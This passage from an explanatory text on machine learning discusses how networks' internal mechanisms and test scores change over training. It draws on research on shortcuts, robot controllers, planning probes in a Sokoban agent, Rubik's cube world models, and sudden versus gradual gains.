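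Saha and colleagues attribute this reversal to a shortcut. The rewards reveal which stones are neighbours on the cube. For example, the neighbours of the stone worth 15 are always the three stones worth 1. Only one of a stone's three neighbours is in the correct half, so a network that always guesses a neighbour gets the exact stone whenever it gets the half right. If it picks among the three at random, it gets the half right only a third of the time. The measured share of guesses in the correct half did dip before it rose. When the researchers removed all the rewards from the input, accuracy fell below 10%, which also suggests that the network relied on them.

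The order of learning therefore depends on the shortcuts in the data as well as on how broad each distinction is. It also depends on the form of the examples. The network learned to combine single steps into sequences of two to five potions at about the same time for every length. When it instead had to work out a single step from a sequence, longer sequences delayed the later stages of learning.

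### When the loss keeps falling but success does not rise

*PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes a robot controller that predicts features of future camera images and uses them to choose its movements. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the controller's success rate was 78.2% after 10,000 training updates, 94.3% after 20,000 and 97.4% after 30,000. It then stayed between 96.5% and 97.4% up to 50,000 updates, although the training loss kept falling.

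A success rate of 97% leaves little room for improvement, so this test can't show whether the controller's predictions got better after 30,000 updates. The loss can't show this either, because it combines errors in the predicted images with errors in the movements. It is also computed on the training data, so part of its decrease may come from memorizing the 1,693 demonstrations.

The flat average also hides changes in opposite directions. LIBERO-Plus varies conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting and the robot's starting position.

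| Test | Success after 30,000 updates | Success after 50,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all tasks | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| LIBERO, varied goals | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 94.6% | 91.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 72.7% | 70.6% |

The 2.9-point drop on long tasks is larger than the 0.8-point spread between repeated evaluations at 30,000 updates. So a developer who chose the last checkpoint for its lower loss would probably get a worse controller for long tasks.

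The controller's success rate is also an indirect measure of the world model. When the researchers blocked all the predicted future states after 30,000 training updates, the controller still succeeded in 93.05% of LIBERO trials. It uses its predictions, but it can do most of these tasks without them.

### Early concepts in a planning agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, followed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent has no separate world model and learned only from rewards. The researchers trained probes on the agent's activations to read the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square.

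The researchers measured how well the probes could read the agent's future moves at checkpoints saved every million moves, covering the first 50 million of the 250 million moves in training. For each checkpoint, they also counted how many more of 1,000 puzzles the agent solved when it had to spend five extra steps computing before it acted. The two measures were strongly correlated within this first fifth of training. The agent benefited reliably from the extra time only at checkpoints where the probes could read its future moves well.

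The correlation doesn't prove that the agent used the information the probes decoded, because two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if they are unrelated. The agent's future moves may also become easier for the probes to predict as it plays more purposefully.

Edits to the trained agent give stronger evidence that it uses its plans. Adding probe directions to its last layer made the agent walk a longer route in 98.8% of the test puzzles, compared with 27.8% for random directions. Repeating these edits at each checkpoint would show whether the agent began to use its plans as soon as probes could decode them.

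### After accuracy levels off

In *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, Li and Lu (2026) trained small networks to track simple states, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For one of their designs, they describe a discovery phase, when accuracy rises sharply, and a refinement phase, when training continues but accuracy is stable. When this network was trained to count ones modulo 3, its accuracy climbed to 0.74, jumped to 0.97 around epoch 50 and stayed high until epoch 300. The gradient, which determines how much each update changes the weights, still had large spikes.

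Li and Lu think that the network was refining its solution during this time, but stable accuracy can't show whether anything improved. They also suggest that a calm gradient after convergence is a sign that the network learned the rule cleanly. Their figures don't support this, because results varied slightly less between runs on the odd-or-even task, where the gradient had large spikes, than on a parenthesis task where it became calm.

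Testing each checkpoint on longer sequences would be more informative. At the end of training, the network's average accuracy on sequences of the training length was 0.96 on the odd-or-even task and 1.00 on counting modulo 3. On sequences four times as long, it was 0.76 and 0.68. However, the paper's text describes three of the five modulo-3 runs as perfect at every length, while its table shows none above 0.75 at the longest. If the table is right, high accuracy during refinement didn't mean that the network had fully learned the rule.

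### Retraining on the agent's own mistakes

More training on the same data may not correct a model's errors in situations the data rarely include. An agent can instead act in the environment, compare the results with the model's predictions, add these new cases to the training data and retrain the model. It then makes new plans and repeats the process.

Suppose that 1% of the transitions in a robot's recordings are on ice, and that its model mispredicts all of those and no others. The model's error rate on held-out recordings is then 1%. But if the model predicts too little slipping, the planner may choose an icy shortcut that puts 40% of the robot's transitions on ice, which raises the error rate to 40%. Another 1,000 transitions from the original source would add about ten icy examples, while 1,000 from the robot's own attempts would add about 400. After retraining, the planner may find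 another route that the model wrongly predicts will work well, so one round of data collection and retraining is usually not enough.

However, the agent's own behaviour doesn't expose every error. If the model wrongly predicts that a good route is blocked, the planner never tries it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Ross and Bagnell show that, if a good model of the data exists, their method can do nearly as well as any policy whose states and actions are similar to those in the training data. The data should therefore also cover what a good policy would do, and they suggest human demonstrations as one source.

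Because of this process, a tester should compare checkpoints on both a fixed test set and new data from the current agent. The fixed set lets the tester compare an early model with a late one, but it may not contain the situations that the latest plans lead to. If the error falls on the fixed set but rises on the new data, this suggests that the planner has found another weakness in the model.

### Learning the cube before solving it

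*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) studied how training on an environment's state affects what a network learns later. Its transformers received a scrambled Rubik's cube and had to output the moves that solve it. Some learned only from optimal solutions. Others first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves, and a third group learned to predict colours and solutions at the same time.

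Probes read the cube's state more accurately from the networks that had learned to predict colours. Editing the state that the probes read also changed these networks' moves as intended more often. The table shows the percentage of full-sized cubes that each type of network solved. In the last column, reinforcement learning on the network's own attempts replaces the second half of the solutions.

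| Training on the state | Half of the solutions | All solutions | Half, then own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Before the solutions | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Together with the solutions | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

The networks in the last row were trained on the same solutions as those in the first, so their advantage came from the information about the state. This kind of training is possible only when the developer knows the true state after every move.

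The table also includes a recent experiment in which learning from their own attempts raised the networks' success rate by 2.2–4.4 percentage points, while training on more solutions raised it by 0.3–1.1 points. The reward depended only on whether an attempt solved the cube, so it improved the networks' choice of moves without directly correcting their predictions of the cube's state. The training methods also differed, so the source of the data may not explain the whole gap.

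In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues varied only the amount of training on the state and compared 41 networks for each size of cube. The correlation between probe accuracy and the later gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the full-sized one. Excluding the networks with the least accurate probes raised these correlations to 0.94 and 0.84.

On the smaller cube, the network with no training on the state solved almost no cubes before or after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning raised the best network's success rate from 12.9% to 37.7%. On the full-sized cube, it added 6.4 points for the network with no training on the state and 6.1 points for the network with the most. There, the better world model mainly helped by giving the network a higher success rate before reinforcement learning began, 38.3% instead of 12.1%.

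Training on the state also uses data that could have gone into learning solutions. When a fixed amount of data was split between the two, success after long training was highest with about one eighth of the data used for the state. With shorter training, a larger share was better.

### Gradual improvement or a new mechanism?

The way a tester calculates a score can make it rise suddenly during training, even if the network has not discovered a new way of working. Suppose a rollout counts as correct only if all 50 steps are right, and errors are independent. As accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the share of correct rollouts rises from 0.5% to 61% and then to 95%. The tester can check for this effect by also plotting the accuracy of single steps.

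Many small changes inside a network can also add up to a sudden change in performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work on induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a pattern by copying what followed an earlier occurrence. Many of these heads developed gradually and their contributions were largely additive, even though overall performance changed abruptly. In other cases, the network's internals and its performance both seem to change gradually. The fractal of belief states sharpened as the loss fell, and the orbit networks' map of positions became more accurate with more training data.

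The mechanism can also change without a jump. For example, if a network trained on the five-position row switched from counting moves to updating a position, no test of its answers on legal histories could detect the change.

If the network is only getting better at what it already does, it should make the same kinds of mistakes less often, and the same edits to its activations should keep working, perhaps with greater effect. If its mechanism changes, it may start to make different mistakes, get some cases wrong that it used to get right, or rely on different parts of its input. In the Alchemy experiment, the network temporarily got worse at choosing the correct half, which suggests that its mechanism changed, because steady improvement in a single method wouldn't make it worse at one part of the task.

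The network may have replaced a shortcut with a more general method if its accuracy rises suddenly on unfamiliar cases, such as longer sequences or detours, while staying flat on familiar ones. The tester should look at each training run separately, because averaging runs that jump at different times can produce a smooth curve. A change in behaviour shows only that something inside the network has changed. To identify the mechanism, the tester has to switch off or edit the same components at checkpoints before and after the change and compare the effects.
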